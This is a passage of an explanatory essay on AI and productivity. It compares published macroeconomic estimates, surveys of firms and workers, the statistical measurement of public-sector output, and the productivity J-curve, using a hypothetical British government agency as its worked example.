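A 2% gain is possible. If checking applications for missing documents takes 5% of all staff hours, and an AI agent takes over 80% of that work, it frees 4% of the agency's hours, however many people use a chatbot. If the agency puts half of that time to use, the gain is 2%. But the number of licences isn't evidence that this has happened.

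The 0.31% is close to an estimate based on what British civil servants report. In the Civil Service People Survey, 27% said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. If each of them saved exactly one hour of a 37-hour week, the saving would be 0.73% of all civil servants' time, or 0.36% if half of it were lost. Some save more than an hour, which would raise the figure, but people also tend to overestimate the time they save. In the government's Copilot trial, users themselves estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, or nearly 6% of a 37-hour week.

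### What the published estimates assume

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4%, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by 0.66% over the decade. The 23% is the adoption rate in this calculation, and it came from research on the cost of computer vision, not from a survey of use.

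Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) adapted this method in an OECD paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They multiplied a 30% gain on tasks done with AI by the share of each sector's tasks that AI can speed up and the share of firms that adopt it. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve based on electricity in the slow case, computers and the internet in the middle case, and mobile phones in the fast case. In these projections, between 30% and about 60% of firms in Britain and the United States use AI in their core business by 2034, which adds between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, or output per worker. AI adds between 0.2 and 0.8 points a year in Japan and Italy, where adoption is lower and manufacturing is a larger part of the economy.

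The OECD economists judged that AI could speed up 50% to 80% of tasks in finance and similar services, depending on how capable it is. If those sectors adopted AI at the national rate, their gain over ten years would be 4.5% in the slow case (30% × 50% × 30%) and 14.4% in the fast case (30% × 80% × 60%).

Filippucci and colleagues counted only regular use of AI in core functions, because an ordinary adoption rate, which includes occasional use such as drafting an email now and then, would be too high for this formula. The formula still assumes that an adopting firm uses AI for every task it could speed up, and that all the time saved counts as higher productivity. The second assumption fits a firm that can take on more customers better than it fits an office with a fixed caseload.

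A looser definition of adoption would have given absurd results. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, already above the rate in the fastest OECD scenario for 2034. A forecaster who put 69% into the formula would conclude that a decade's gains had already arrived, yet nine in ten of the same executives reported no effect on productivity in the past three years.

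Adoption rates are only one reason that estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026), lists published estimates that range from below 1% to 35% of total factor productivity over a decade. The studies it cites put the share of tasks AI could help with at 23% to 80%, and the gain on each task at 15% to 55%. Multiplying the two low figures gives 3.5% and multiplying the two high ones gives 44%, even before applying an adoption rate. For Britain, the paper cites a range of 0.1% to 0.5% a year. It calls surveys that ask firms whether they use AI "only rough proxies" for effective adoption.

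The British government's estimate for its own services assumes the most adoption. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that "full potential digitisation" would bring savings and productivity benefits of over £45 billion a year, or 4% to 7% of public spending. A minister later told Parliament that £36 billion would come from automating routine tasks, £6 billion from reducing fraud and £4 billion from moving services online (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). Officials produced the estimate by analysing the Civil Service and scaling the results up to the rest of the public sector.

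*Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* (Dunton, 2025) reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the £45 billion a "jackpot". The figure is the potential benefit if everything is digitised, not a forecast. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and technology, complained that the government gave no time frame and relied partly on extrapolations. The minister also said in the answer that a "sizable proportion" of the benefits would be cashable, meaning that budgets could shrink, and that officials were still working out how much investment would be needed.

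If the £36 billion assumes that the public sector automates every suitable task and uses all the time it frees, then automating a quarter of those tasks and using half the time would bring £4.5 billion, an eighth as much. Private consultants also start from full adoption. To estimate the value of AI to Britain, BCG calculates the rise in GDP "at full adoption" and then scales it to get annual figures for ten years.

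| Estimate | Adoption it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Firms use AI for 23% of exposed tasks within ten years | 0.66% higher productivity after ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | 30% to about 60% of British and American firms use AI intensively by 2034 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year on labour productivity growth |
| British government, 2025 | Full digitisation of public services, with no date | Over £45 billion a year |

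### What firms and workers report

*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, a government survey published in October 2026, found that the share of British businesses using AI doubled from 16% to 32% in a year. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade based it on 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April. Another survey, cited by Bellon and colleagues, had already found 34% adoption in Britain in mid-2025, so the level depends on who asks and how. The doubling is better evidence than the level because it comes from two rounds of the same survey.

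The effects were much smaller than the rise in use. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, writes that half of adopters reported a modest increase in productivity. On operating costs, 24% reported a reduction, 9% an increase and 64% no immediate effect. Only 14% of businesses rated AI as highly or critically important to their operations. If that 14% is a share of AI users rather than of all businesses, fewer than one British business in 20 depends heavily on AI.

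Twice as many firms reported higher productivity as reported lower costs. That would happen if staff finished tasks sooner but the firm kept paying them for the same hours. Productivity gains may also be easier to claim than cost savings, since a manager can check the costs.

Use was light in the four-country survey too. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI saved a quarter of that time, it would save about 22 minutes, under 1% of a 40-hour week. If their staff used it about as much, few executives would notice a difference in their firm's results, which is consistent with their reports of no effect. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

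In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teachers and office clerks, in 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, so their results don't depend on executives' impressions. AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time, close to the 2.5% that regular users save in the imaginary agency.

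The Danish records are hard to exaggerate, and they make a large early effect on jobs or wages unlikely. They are weaker evidence about output, because a teacher on a nationally agreed salary earns the same even if she plans her lessons faster. The study also covers only the first two years of ChatGPT.

Two studies disagree on whether more productive firms use AI more. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, found that labour productivity did not distinguish British firms that used AI in 2023 from those that didn't. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at more productive firms at a later date, which may explain some of the difference. Neither result shows whether AI made firms more productive or productive firms were quicker to try it.

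### Where the gains are larger

Filippucci and colleagues cite experiments in which AI raised performance on single tasks by around 14% in customer service and up to 56% in coding. These figures belong in the third part of the calculation, the time saved in assisted hours, so they don't conflict with a gain of 0.31% for an agency. If the imaginary agency's staff saved 56% of the time in assisted hours instead of 25%, its gain would still be only 0.7%, because a quarter of the staff use AI for a tenth of their hours.

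The OECD economists settled on 30% because the tasks in these experiments may have suited AI unusually well. But their measure of which tasks AI can speed up starts from the language models of 2023. AI has improved a lot since then, so both the number of suitable tasks and the gain on each are probably higher now.

Effects also appear larger where firms build AI into how they operate. Etheridge and Morais, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, analysed a British Chambers of Commerce survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized firms from early 2026. Over half used AI, mostly general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and about one in ten had a system tailored to their own operations. Roughly one in five firms with tailored systems said AI had directly led them to cut staff, compared with 3% of those that used only general tools. The tailored group is small, at about 70 firms, and firms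 that already wanted to cut staff may have been more likely to order a tailored system. Still, a survey that asked only whether firms used AI would not have shown this difference.

The biggest gain so far may be in AI research itself, if METR is right about the speed-up at Anthropic and AI accounts for much of it. Most of Anthropic's technical staff presumably use AI for a large share of their hours, and the company can put any time it saves into further experiments. Before a benefits office could expect a similar gain, its staff would need to use AI as widely and for as much of their work, and the office would need an equally productive use for the time saved.

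### Counting what government produces

Even if AI made a government office much better at its work, the economic statistics might not show it. Statisticians value a firm's output at what customers pay. Most public services have no price, so statisticians traditionally value them at what they cost to provide: staff pay, running costs and the wear on buildings and equipment. An annual software licence is a running cost, so buying one raises measured output even if nobody uses the software.

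The alternative is to count what an office does. Suppose a permit office costs £10 million a year and decides 100,000 applications. The table shows what happens to its measured output under each method. Productivity, in the last column, is applications decided divided by cost.

| What happens | Output valued at cost | Output counted in applications | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office buys £200,000 of AI licences that nobody uses | Up 2% | No change | Down 2% |
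| It buys the licences and decides 10% more applications | Up 2% | Up 10% | Up 7.8% |
| It buys the licences, spends £500,000 less on staff and decides the same number | Down 3% | No change | Up 3.1% |
| Staff use free chatbots and decide 3% more | No change | Up 3% | Up 3% |

When public output is valued at cost, an office that buys AI licences and never uses them shows the same output as one that spends the same amount and gets much more done. An office that uses AI to do the same work for less money is recorded as producing less. Unreported use of free tools doesn't show up, because it adds nothing to the office's costs. Measured productivity can't change under this method, because output is defined as the cost of the inputs.

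Britain has gone further than most countries in counting public services directly, largely since a 2005 review by the economist Tony Atkinson. For health care, the Office for National Statistics counts treatments and gives more weight to the expensive ones. For schools, it counts the pupils taught. It adjusts some of these counts for quality, using evidence such as exam results. For services with no obvious unit to count, such as defence, it has traditionally assumed that output grows in line with inputs.

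Direct counts also miss some benefits. If AI helps a teacher plan her lessons in half the time and she stops working on Sunday evenings, she still teaches the same number of pupils for the same salary. Unless her pupils' results improve, neither measured output nor measured productivity changes, although she is better off. A permit office that makes fewer mistakes would also show no gain unless somebody adjusted the count for errors.

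By these measures, British public services have hardly become more productive. Productivity grew by 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, during two decades of digital programmes, according to official figures that Esnaashari and colleagues cite. It rose by 1.4% in 2023 but was still around 4% below its pre-pandemic level, a shortfall nearly as large as the total gain of about 4.5% between 1997 and 2019.

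A single gain of 0.31% would equal about a year and a half of growth at the old rate, and the finance director's 2% would equal ten years. Given that history, officials should want good evidence before they budget for 2%. A true gain of 0.31% would also be very hard to detect in national figures that moved by 1.4% in one year for other reasons.

### The productivity J-curve

Optimists have a good reply to the low early estimates. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argued that a general-purpose technology needs a lot of investment that statisticians mostly don't record, such as training staff and redesigning how they work. While firms make these investments, staff spend time on work that isn't counted as output, so measured productivity falls below true productivity. Later the investments raise output without being counted as inputs, and measured productivity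 rises above the true level. The measured path dips and then climbs, like a J.

In the imaginary agency, the dip depends on how many of the trained staff become regular users. Suppose the agency gives its 250 regular users a 20-hour course, the length of the one in Brazil's Federal District. That takes 5,000 hours, and at a gain of 125 hours a week the agency recovers them in 40 weeks. If it trains all 1,000 staff and the same 250 become regular users, the course takes 20,000 hours, which the agency recovers in just over three years. In the first year its output would fall by about 0.65%, even if the gains started at once, so an evaluator who looked only at that year would call the project a failure.

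Productivity gains can come long after people adopt a technology. Filippucci and colleagues note that computers and communications technology added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth during the boom that began in the mid-1990s, long after offices first bought computers. Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, also expects a delay with AI. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), it thinks AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade.

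During the dip, a technology with no benefit looks the same as one whose benefits are delayed, much as a slow start on a diffusion curve can mean either a delay or a low ceiling. In Peru, ten years of records from the schools that received laptops showed no late improvement in academic results. The argument predicts a later rise only for organisations that make the extra investments, so the test is whether they are making them.

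The evidence from Britain is mixed. Among businesses that use AI or plan to, 65% expect to spend more on it, Ingham reports. But the average number of AI technologies each business uses has changed little since 2023, according to Britain's statistics office, the ONS. In its June 2026 survey, 15% of businesses with at least ten employees said more than half their staff used AI in their daily work. The ONS treats these figures as early indications, because the questions are new and large firms often don't know the answer.

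Public bodies may find it harder to pay for training and redesigning work than for licences, because training and redesign are mostly running costs that continue long after the launch. The 2025 government review found that British public bodies could get capital funding more easily than money for day-to-day running costs, and that budgets favoured new programmes over improving existing systems. Only one in five of the officials it surveyed thought the funding model allowed them to invest in digital services and run them effectively. An agency funded in this way could go through the initial drop in productivity without reaching the later gains.
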